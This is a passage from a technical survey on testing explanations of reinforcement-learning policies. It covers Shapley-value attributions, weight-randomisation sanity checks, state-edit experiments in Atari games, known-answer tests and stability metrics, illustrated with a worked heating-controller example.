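At the first junction, both roads are equally long, so both features score 0 for the return. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and gives a return of −1, while the correct turn gives 9. Choosing at random would average 4, and the two features share the remaining 5 points equally. The predicted return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, so each sign moves the prediction half a point away from the average of 8.5, even though the sign at the first junction has no effect on the return.

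A small grid world in the 2023 SVERL paper has the same mismatch. The best action is north in every square, so no feature can affect the return. But squares nearer the goal have higher Q-values, and Shapley values of the Q-value give the vertical coordinate a score of −0.5 in the starting squares. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, explaining the predicted value instead misses features that do affect the return. Every position leads to a draw, so the predicted value is always 0 and every square scores 0. When the output is the return, the opponent's two marks score highest, because without them the agent might not block the winning line.

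Averaging these scores over states can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to the probability of an action, over all the states the policy visits, is always zero. In the road-sign example, the direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The importance measure of Engelhardt and colleagues avoids this cancellation by using absolute values, but doesn't show which way a feature changed the action.

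Exact SVERL values can be computed only for small problems. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate them. One network learns the policy's average output for any set of known features, and another uses the first to learn the Shapley values. Missing features are replaced with a special value only in the inputs to these new networks, which learn its meaning in training.

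In a 53-state version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the exact values can be computed, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Errors in the first network carried over into the second, but for behaviour, replacing the first network with single sampled states removed this problem and halved the training time. The method also converged on games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can check those values, because the training error measures only how well the second network fits the first. Continuous states remain difficult because past data contain few states that match a given set of features.

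*BXRL* proposes a further kind of output, any number that measures a pattern of behaviour across many states. For a self-driving car, tailgating could be measured as the average probability of not slowing down when the car in front is close. This would suit cases where no single action needs explaining, such as a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The proposal is untested, as *BXRL* doesn't implement it.

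### Should a faithful attribution predict the return?

A controller's purpose is to collect reward, so it seems reasonable to expect that hiding the features behind its actions will reduce that reward. Testers rely on this expectation when they check feature scores by measuring the loss of performance. Some evidence supports it. Importance and return were correlated in five of the six tasks that Engelhardt and colleagues tested. In Kim and Park's robot study, ranking inputs by their immediate effect on the action was also much better than a random ranking at finding the inputs that the robot needed to succeed.

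But explaining an action is different from explaining the return. A faithful attribution of the vehicle's first turn must credit the road sign, and a test based on return would count this as a mistake. The same happens whenever the alternatives are almost equally good. If heating is worth −1 and staying off is worth −1.05, a feature that decides the action by itself can change the return by at most 0.05.

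Hiding a feature from the agent doesn't change the environment, so it can affect the return only by changing the agent's actions. If an attribution gives a feature no effect on any action in any state, but hiding that feature lowers the return, the attribution is wrong about how the policy responds to that replacement. A large loss of return doesn't refute an attribution that only gives the feature a low average importance, which is a much weaker claim.

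A fairer test would record how much hiding each feature changes both the actions and the return. Engelhardt and colleagues report only the returns. Their Hopper results could therefore mean that SHAP's estimates of how much each feature affects the actions were wrong, or that the estimates were right but even a small change in the actions makes the robot fall.

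## Control experiments: randomised weights, altered states and known answers

If a robot falls over when a tester hides a feature with a low importance score, either the score or the test could be at fault. Control experiments help determine which, because the tester knows in advance what a correct explanation would have to look like. The tester can randomise the network's weights and check whether the explanation changes, alter the game's state and check whether the agent reacts as predicted, or explain a system whose workings are already known.

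### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the weight test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and computed the saliency map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until they had randomised every layer. If a method's maps hardly change during this process, they can't be showing what the network learned.

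They measured the change in three ways: rank correlation between the pixels' scores; structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images; and HOG similarity, which compares the edges in the two maps. On a large classifier randomised in 17 stages, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map at every stage, even when the network was completely random.

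With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. But the signs of the scores became random almost at once, so the rank correlation fell to about zero for signed scores, although it stayed high for absolute values.

A map of absolute Shapley values can miss a complete reversal in a controller's behaviour. The heating controller's output layer multiplies $\max(e, 2d)$ by 2 and $p$ by −1. If a tester replaces these weights with −2 and 1, the controller does the opposite of what it did before. The Shapley values at the example state change from 1, 1 and −1 to −1, −1 and 1, but their absolute values stay the same.

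Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. They then compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, and found that some looked strikingly similar. Someone who expects the pictured object to matter would probably accept either image as an explanation.

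### The same check on Atari agents

The weight-randomisation test can be applied to reinforcement learning in the same way as before, but the label-shuffling test cannot, because there are no labels. Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on their four Atari agents before the insertion tests described in the previous section. They compared each new map with both the original and an inverted copy of the original and kept the higher similarity, so a map that had only changed sign counted as unchanged.

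Most of the perturbation methods did about as well as the best gradient methods had done on classifiers. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which Huber and colleagues call Noise Sensitivity. Its maps barely changed when the output layer's weights were randomised, which is a serious fault because that layer turns the network's internal features into a score for each action.

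Huber and colleagues tried two repairs. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Changing the formula to use only the fall in the chosen action's score, instead of the squared changes in every action's score, greatly increased the dependence on the output layer.

The heating controller shows why the formula matters. Let the score for heating be $2\max(e, 2d)$ and the score for staying off be $p$. Swapping the two actions' output weights gives a controller that heats exactly when the original stays off. The table shows both formulas at the example state, before and after the swap.

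| Inputs set to zero | All actions, original | All actions, swapped | Heating only, original | Heating only, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and forecast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The all-actions formula gives the same scores for two controllers that always disagree. Something similar happens on average with random weights. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and the output weights $W$ for $m$ actions are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

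$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2 = m\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

So the map mostly shows how much each blur disturbs the hidden layer, which the output weights don't affect. The trained network's map will look much the same if the patches that disturb the hidden layer most also change the action scores most. Huber and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the original formula picks up a general disturbance of the outputs. They see their result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' complaint that this method mixes up the actions.

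LIME also scored badly on HOG similarity, but this result is probably misleading. HOG similarity compares edges, and LIME's maps have edges at the borders between regions of the screen because LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score. Those borders stay the same whatever the network's weights are. On the other two measures, LIME's maps changed as they should.

### What passing the check proves

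*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, calls sensitivity to the weights a "necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness". It isn't sufficient because, if a method calculated the right Shapley values but attached them to the wrong inputs, its explanations would change just as much as a correct method's when the weights were randomised.

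To calibrate their similarity measures, Huber and colleagues compared 100 pairs of random maps and got average similarities between about 0.01 and 0.04. A method that drew a new random map each time would therefore also get a nearly perfect score on this test.

This affects real methods because gradient maps of deep networks are noisy. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the randomised network. With less noise, the gradient maps changed less when the network was randomised, so they did worse on the test. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

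Hedström and colleagues also object to starting at the output layer, because the lower layers stay intact and keep passing on the features they learned. If the heating controller's output weights become $w_1$ and $w_2$, the Shapley values at the example state are $w_1/2$ for the room, $w_1/2$ for the forecast and $w_2$ for the price. The room and the forecast tie whatever weights the tester draws, because the "max" in the lower layers is unchanged. A perfectly faithful explanation would keep this part of its pattern, so a small change at the first stage doesn't prove that the method is faulty. But a faithful method can't give the same map for every network.

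Their other proposal drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures how complex a map's scores are before and after every layer has been randomised:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A method that always returns the same kind of noise should get about 0, which fixes the problem with noise. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so shuffling the scores around the image would leave the result unchanged.

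The new measure ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing one of the best-known conclusions from 2018. It also ranked a random map above some real methods in a few settings. Randomising the weights changed the explanations from all ten methods to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing the yes-or-no version of the test, though all scored poorly in absolute terms. They also checked the reliability of the original test and the two new versions, which scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

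*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* found that methods rank differently on weight randomisation than on tests of faithfulness to the model's output. In the Atari results, occlusion likewise passed the weight test but did no better than random maps in some of the insertion tests. Weight randomisation is therefore useful for ruling out methods whose maps never change, but it is a poor way to choose between the rest.

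### From a saliency map to a hypothesis

Even an accurate saliency map shows only that changing certain pixels changes the network's output. Atrey and colleagues studied what people conclude from the maps beyond this. They reviewed 46 claims from 11 papers and found that 40 went beyond saying what the agent focused on and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had further experiments behind them. One of those experiments collected more saliency maps from more runs of the game, so just two claims were backed by a test that changed what the agent saw.

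Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a fixed form: something is salient, so the agent has learned to represent it in a certain way, which leads to a certain behaviour. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball hit the bricks from behind. The popular explanation is that the bricks around the gap are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and so moves the paddle to aim the ball there. Written in this form, the claim predicts what should happen when the tunnel moves.

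Atrey and colleagues tested such predictions by editing the state of the game instead of the picture. They used Toybox, a collection of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then draws the screen as usual. The blurs and masks used to make most saliency maps change only pixels and can produce screens that the game would never draw.

Suppose the heating controller also received the wall temperature. Overwriting the room reading with 20 degrees would give it a warm room with cold walls, while actually warming the house would change both readings. State edits, however, can change too much. A tester who warmed the house by waiting for a mild day would also change the forecast, and couldn't tell whether the controller had switched the heating off because of the room temperature or the forecast. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

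### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues moved the wall of bricks sideways and, in other trials, mirrored it. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original saliency pattern still didn't return. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having learned to aim at tunnels in general.

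The hypothesis is about where the agent sends the ball, but the experiment measured saliency on the tunnel. An agent could aim at tunnels on the right and ignore those on the left, perhaps because it usually opens them on the right. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel at each position would test the hypothesis more directly.

The second game, Amidar, is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route through the maze. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

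- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The experiment used 50 samples of 1,000 steps. The edits lowered the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.041 to 0.274, and statistically significant for just one of the four edits. Even these correlations may be too high, because saliency was set to zero for the steps after an early death, which by itself would tend to link lost saliency with lost reward.

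The agent did worse when the score display changed, so the display clearly affects its behaviour, and the low correlations don't mean that the saliency map was wrong to highlight it. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or how much harm a particular change would do. The hypothesis about the agent's route is still open. It predicts a loss of reward, but a strange number on the screen could also disturb an agent that used the score in some other way.

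In the last case, the enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching out for them. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured it again. If the agent does watch out for nearby enemies, both correlations should be negative.

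| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 looks like a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value close to zero. For enemy 4, distance and saliency had a modest correlation in the predicted direction, although Atrey and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated. People who watched the maps therefore had some basis for seeing a link. The correlation disappeared when the enemy was moved deliberately. The p-values imply only about 130 data points for that second measurement, but this is enough to make a true correlation as strong as −0.275 unlikely. Something else in the game probably changed along with the distance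 and made this enemy more salient.

These experiments count against people's interpretations of saliency maps but don't show that the pixel scores are wrong. A perturbation score measures how much the output changes when a tester blurs one patch of one screen, so moving the tunnel on another screen can't invalidate it. The Breakout maps may even have been accurate despite the mistaken interpretation, since a faithful map should be lopsided if the policy treats the left and right sides of the screen differently.

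The method works only in games whose state can be edited. Atrey and colleagues also warn that it wouldn't work well for repeated edits on agents with memory, because such agents can carry information from one edit to the next.

### Saliency tracked over training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and tracks each object's share through training. The screens stay the same throughout, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the weights, so its shares would be the same at every stage.

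In Breakout, the saliency of agents trained with each of four algorithms at first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but stayed near 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. If these shares reflect what the agents rely on, changing the look of the bricks should hurt the performance of the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more.

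When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. In a control experiment, recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks instead, an area with a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The losses therefore weren't simply due to unfamiliar colours somewhere on the screen. Three other saliency methods confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN put more weight on the bricks.

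This is better evidence than most saliency studies offer, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the comparison covers only four algorithms, and those that learn Q-values differ from the others in many ways besides their saliency. The result doesn't contradict the one from Amidar, because saliency can be good at showing which objects an agent depends on and still be useless for predicting how much a particular change to one object will reduce the agent's performance.

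A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, hitting the second ball earned no reward, and in another it did. Each of the 20 agents per variant played 100 trials in which it could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes went for it.

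The evidence from a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons is weaker. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, which could mean that they had memorised where the buttons were. The buttons had higher saliency for other agents, which were trained with buttons that moved (p = 0.009). This is consistent with memorisation, but the two groups of agents learned different tasks. Moving the buttons for the first group would show whether those agents had memorised the positions.

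### Systems whose workings are known

The most direct control is to explain something the tester already understands. For example, the tester can design the training data so that a model can hardly succeed without using a particular feature, then check whether the explanation picks out that feature. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends also reporting the model's accuracy, because a model that failed the task may not have learned the intended rule. Even an accurate model may have found another way to reach the answer.

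*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) avoids this doubt for image classifiers by controlling which parts of the input can influence the output. Any attribution to a part that cannot influence the output is then a mistake, whatever the network learned.

A test like this is convincing because it relies on few assumptions about the right scores. Even complete knowledge of a system doesn't always determine those scores, as with the heating controller, where conflicting scores were correct. But most people would agree that an input the controller never uses should score zero, although Shapley values with conditional replacement can give such an input a nonzero score.

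The most ambitious test so far on a system whose workings are known uses the Atari console itself. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) was inspired by a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the console. They found structure that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip was organised. Nobody could test gradient-based explanations in the same way, because a chip works in discrete steps and has no useful gradients.

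Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in software in two programming languages. On all 64 games they tested, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of working memory and every pixel of the screen. The causes of each pixel are therefore known down to the individual instruction. To get gradients as well, they used a straight-through estimator. The program runs with the exact, discrete values, but the gradient is computed as if each hard switch were smooth.

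The tester needs the same trick for the heating controller if the output is the action, 1 for heating and 0 for staying off. A small change in the price doesn't affect the action at the example state, so the true gradient is 0. If the tester replaces the action with the smooth function $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha m})$ of the margin $m$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the room input), the price gets a gradient of −0.197 when the sharpness $\alpha$ is 1 and −0.015 when $\alpha$ is 6. The sign is informative, but the size depends on the tester's choice of $\alpha$. Maier and colleagues accordingly call their gradients surrogates, not the machine's real derivatives.

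The demonstration used one scene from Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon left and right. An ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of pixels. This would wrongly suggest that the joystick doesn't affect the screen. When the position was smoothed over neighbouring pixels, 100% of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement correctly gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

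This shows that the console can catch a wrong explanation, but it gives little help in deciding which explanation methods to trust. Maier and colleagues compared two ways of computing a gradient and didn't rank any of the usual attribution methods. They also knew where the ordinary gradient would fail and designed the smoothing to fix it, so the perfect score is mainly a check that their software works. A simple perturbation test, pushing the joystick and seeing which pixels change, would also have found the cannon.

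The results don't carry over to trained networks either, because the experiments included no learned agent. If a tester connected one to the console, they would know every step from the joystick to the screen, but the step from the screen back to the joystick would still be a network that nobody can interpret. The console could still make experiments like those of Atrey and colleagues more precise, because the tester could change one byte of the game's memory and know exactly which pixels changed as a result.

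Testing explanations of a policy requires knowing the policy's rules, as with those that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand. The decision trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted could also be used, since the 769-node tree for Pong plays perfectly and the path through it lists every test behind each action. Perturbation methods and Shapley values could be checked against those paths. Gradient methods would need a neural network built to follow the same rules, because a tree's output is constant between its thresholds.

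## Whether explanations hold steady when the input barely changes

Sensors are imprecise, so a thermometer may read 19.00 degrees and then 19.01 in a room whose temperature hasn't changed. If the controller keeps heating but its explanation switches from the cold room to the cold forecast, the engineer can't tell which explanation to act on.

### Four measurements with one name

Researchers use the word "stability" for four different things:

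- Under small input changes, the tester compares the explanation of a state with those of slightly altered states. Without a qualifier, "stability" has this meaning below.
- Under the explainer's own randomness, the tester explains exactly the same state several times. LIME and most practical versions of SHAP draw random samples, so two runs rarely agree exactly.
- Under retraining, the tester explains the same state for policies that differ only in the random seed of their training.
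- Over time, the tester compares the explanations of successive steps in an episode.

The names vary from paper to paper. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use "stability" for repeated random runs and "regularity" for nearby inputs. Their regularity score is the average cosine similarity between the explanation of a state and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the data:

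$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s' \in N_k(s)} \frac{\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')}{\lVert\phi(s)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(s')\rVert}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature scores. Their stability score averages the same cosine over all pairs of runs. A cosine ignores the size of the scores, so an explanation that doubled every score would still count as unchanged.

### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest result within a distance $\epsilon$ of the state:

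$$\hat L(s) = \max_{\lVert s'-s\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s')\rVert}{\lVert s - s'\rVert}$$

The local Lipschitz estimate measures how stable an explanation is, with lower values meaning more stable. If the forecast fall $d$, an input to the heating controller, increases from 0.49 to 0.51 while $e = 1$ and $p = 1$, the margin rises only from 1 to 1.04, so the heating stays on.

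| Explanation | Scores at $d = 0.49$ | Scores at $d = 0.51$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 0, −1 | 0, 4, −1 | 224 |
| Shapley values | 1.02, 0.98, −1 | 1, 1.04, −1 | 3.2 |

The gradient looks about 70 times less stable, but it is correct both times. The margin responds to the room but not the forecast just below $d = 0.5$, and to the forecast but not the room just above it. The instability is therefore in the policy, and Shapley values show little of it because they average over states in which some inputs are zero.

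The ratio also depends on the size of the step. Between $d = 0.499$ and $0.501$, the gradient's ratio is 2,236, while the Shapley ratio is still 3.2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the ratio can be unbounded for gradients of ordinary networks, whose outputs have many kinks like this one. They propose max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

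$$\max_{\lVert s'-s\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert$$

This gives 4.47 for the gradient at both step sizes.

Both measures depend on units. With the temperatures in Fahrenheit, the gradient's ratio of 224 would drop to 69. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, avoid this by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability (RIS) is

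$$\text{RIS}(s) = \max_{s'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{\phi(s)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{s-s'}{s}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where the inner divisions are feature by feature and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. The Shapley values in the table get about 1.6 in any unit.

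The formula breaks down when a score is near zero. The gradient's score for the forecast is 0 at $d = 0.49$, so its percentage change is undefined. Inputs near zero cause the opposite problem, because a tiny change in them counts as a large percentage and makes the explanation look stable. RIS also depends on the input's zero point. If the controller received the room temperature of 19 degrees instead of the shortfall of 1 degree, a shift of 0.01 degrees would count as 0.05% instead of 1%, and the same change in the explanation would give a RIS 19 times as high.

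Agarwal and colleagues think an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, so they also define two variants. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in a hidden layer of the network. This accounts for cases like $d = 0.5$, where the action stays the same but the controller switches from one input to another. However, it also has a problem with zeros, because many hidden units in common networks output exactly zero.

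Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the absolute change in the model's raw output scores. Between $d = 0.48$ and $0.49$, the heating controller's margin doesn't change, but the Shapley values of the room and the forecast each shift by 0.02. The denominator is then $\epsilon_{\min}$, a constant the tester chooses, so the result is about 28 if the constant is 0.001 and about 280 if it is 0.0001.

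### Choosing the neighbours

Agarwal and colleagues drew 50 slightly noisy copies of each of 100 test inputs. Random copies take little computation, but they can miss the worst case. Suppose the heating controller is at $e = 1$, $d = 0.36$ and $p = 1$, and each input can shift by up to 0.1. The gradient switches from the room to the forecast only if the room input falls and the forecast input rises, each by nearly 0.1, which happens in 1 of 400 random draws. With 50 draws, a tester has an 88% chance of missing the switch and reporting a ratio of 0, when the true maximum is about 35.

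Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour instead, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new point to try. They allowed 200 explanations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For inputs that are categories rather than numbers, they compared only real examples from the test data. Recorded states have the advantage of actually occurring when the controller runs, but the nearest ones may be too far apart to count as small changes.

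### States where the action flips

Some nearby inputs lead to a different action, and their explanations should differ. At $e = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the controller heats when $p = 1.99$ and stays off when $p = 2.01$. If the explained output is the margin of whichever action the controller chose, the Shapley values go from 1, 1 and −1.99 to −1, −1 and 2.01. The ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is 245, even though both explanations are correct for the decisions they explain.

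Agarwal and colleagues therefore count only neighbours with the same predicted class, and their restatement of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric does the same. For a policy the condition is $\pi(s') = \pi(s)$, and for continuous actions the tester has to choose a tolerance. The number of excluded neighbours is worth reporting, because a state close to a flip may lose half of them. In Elashkin and Grumberg's simulated taxi, training shrank the regions of states in which the agent picked up or dropped off a passenger, so a correct pickup may have hardly any neighbours with the same action. Another option is to keep explaining the original action after the flip, which reduces the ratio to 1 in the heating example.

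### The stability results in XRL-Bench

XRL-Bench, Xiong and colleagues' benchmark of game-playing policies, measured relative input stability (RIS) for the same explanation methods as its masking and noise tests. Lower scores mean more stable explanations. The benchmark's formula doesn't require the policy to choose the same action before and after the input changes, so changes of action may have inflated some of the scores.

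| Game | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME | SARFA | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 21.104 | 13.713 | 18.520 | 30.734 | 34.063 | 54.193 | 54.694 |
| Flappy Bird | 7.355 | 10.339 | 10.732 | 11.403 | 14.691 | 10.419 | 11.940 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.623 | 2.800 | 3.134 | 2.646 | 2.871 | 6.408 | 4.878 |
| Dunk City Dynasty | 1.261 | 1.465 | 1.419 | 1.023 | 1.901 | 1.071 | 1.357 |
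| Breakout | 0.375 | 0.109 | 0.659 | – | – | 0.653 | 0.649 |
| Pong | 0.044 | 0.758 | 5.490 | – | – | 2.291 | 3.570 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP gives the most stable explanations. It has the lowest score in three of the six games and never ranks below third, but integrated gradients is clearly better in Cart Pole (13.7 against 21.1) and Breakout (0.109 against 0.375). In Lunar Lander, DeepSHAP's lead over TabularSHAP is less than 1%. Xiong and colleagues also call perturbation-based methods unsatisfactory, yet SARFA, which is perturbation-based, comes second in Dunk City Dynasty, where integrated gradients comes sixth.

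Scores from different games aren't comparable, because they depend on how often features and scores are close to zero. Cart Pole's scores are more than ten times those of Dunk City Dynasty for every method except integrated gradients, for which they are nine times as high. An average over the four tabular games would therefore mostly reflect Cart Pole. It would put integrated gradients (7.1) ahead of DeepSHAP (8.1), whereas averaging their ranks puts DeepSHAP first.

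TabularSHAP's scores also describe the stability of its tree surrogate, whose explanations may stay the same where the policy's behaviour changes.

### Randomness in the explainer

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested whether repeated runs give the same ranking. They explained each input 50 times and estimated the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's score. The distance between two features is

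$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distances from one another all reach a chosen threshold.

They tested classifiers on four tabular datasets, using 50 inputs from each. For random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every input in two of the datasets, for 96% in another and for 74% in the last. DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, was often close to the random control. SHAP did so well on the first two datasets because it had enough samples to return practically identical scores every time, which is not evidence that its explanations were correct.

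The heating controller shows the effect of computation. At $d = 0.49$, the room's Shapley value is 1.02 and the forecast's is 0.98. If a tester estimates them from 100 random orders of adding the features, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the distance between the two is 0.28. With 10,000 orders, the distance rises to 0.98. At $d = 0.5$ the two values are equal, so no amount of computation can separate them. Conti and colleagues likewise found that $k$ fell when they made the true importance values closer together.

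Sampling noise can also distort tests of small input changes. With 100 random orders, two runs on the same state differ by an average of about 0.16. Dividing this by the input change of 0.02 gives a ratio of about 8, more than twice the true Shapley ratio of 3.2. Using the same random orders for both states avoids the problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that perturbation-based methods were less stable than gradient-based ones, and sampling noise may be part of the reason.

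### Retraining and successive steps

Few studies test whether explanations survive retraining. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that saliency studies of agents typically show maps from a single trained agent for a few decisions. One exception is Afifi's vehicle-routing study, in which retrained copies agreed on the most important customer only about half the time.

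Explanations also change during training. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for explaining and constraining agents, includes an example in which the gradients of a pole-balancing agent's Q-values spiked early in training and levelled off as the agent improved. The explanation method stayed the same, so the changes came from the policy or the states it visited. *SafeRL-Lite* also reports that "feature 0", labelled as the pole's angle, became dominant, and says this matches physical intuition. In the standard version of the task, feature 0 is the cart's position, so the match may rest on a wrong label.

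Successive steps differ because the controller has acted, so some change in the explanation is expected. Suppose an hour of heating warms the room from $e = 1$ to $e = 0.6$, with $d = 0.5$ and $p = 1$. The room's Shapley value falls from 1 to 0.6 and the forecast's rises from 1 to 1.4, as they should, because the room now matters less.

Many game-playing agents receive several recent frames at once, which allows a stricter test. Each frame moves to an older position at the next step, so the tester can compare its scores in both positions. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) tests classifiers in a similar way, placing the same window of data at different positions in an input padded with random noise and comparing the feature rankings at the matching locations. A controller may rightly rely more on the newest frame, though, so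 lower scores for older frames aren't necessarily a fault.

### Noise and attacks

Anyone who can slightly alter a controller's input may be able to change the explanation without changing the action. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{s'} \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert s'-s\rVert \le \epsilon,\ \ \pi(s') = \pi(s)$$

which is max-sensitivity with the same-action condition, so a worst-case stability test is also an attack. Raising the heating controller's forecast input by 0.02 is enough to move the gradient's entire temperature score from the room to the forecast. In an image classifier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but gave a very different saliency map.

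*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test on continuous controllers. It attacked four agents that learn a model of their surroundings from camera images and use it to choose actions. The attacks altered each pixel slightly, in the direction that most disrupted some part of the agent, such as its action or its estimate of the state's value. Random noise did much less harm than these attacks. On ten control tasks, the most robust agent scored 0.82 out of 1 under random noise and 0.35 to 0.42 under the attacks, averaged over the same range of noise levels.

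They also computed saliency maps for one frame of a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. To do this, they covered patches of the image and recorded how the action changed. Under attack, the share of saliency on the target fell for all four agents, from an average of 3.4% to 2.3%. The centre of the saliency moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two.

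This is weak evidence that the explanations are unstable. The attacks were designed to disrupt the policy, so the maps may have correctly shown that the policy had started using other parts of the image. Zhang, Tan and colleagues don't say whether the action changed in that frame, or how much saliency an evenly spread map would put on the target. That baseline matters because the maps' entropies are about 0.98. If these are fractions of the maximum, which the values suggest, saliency was spread almost evenly over the frame even before the attack.

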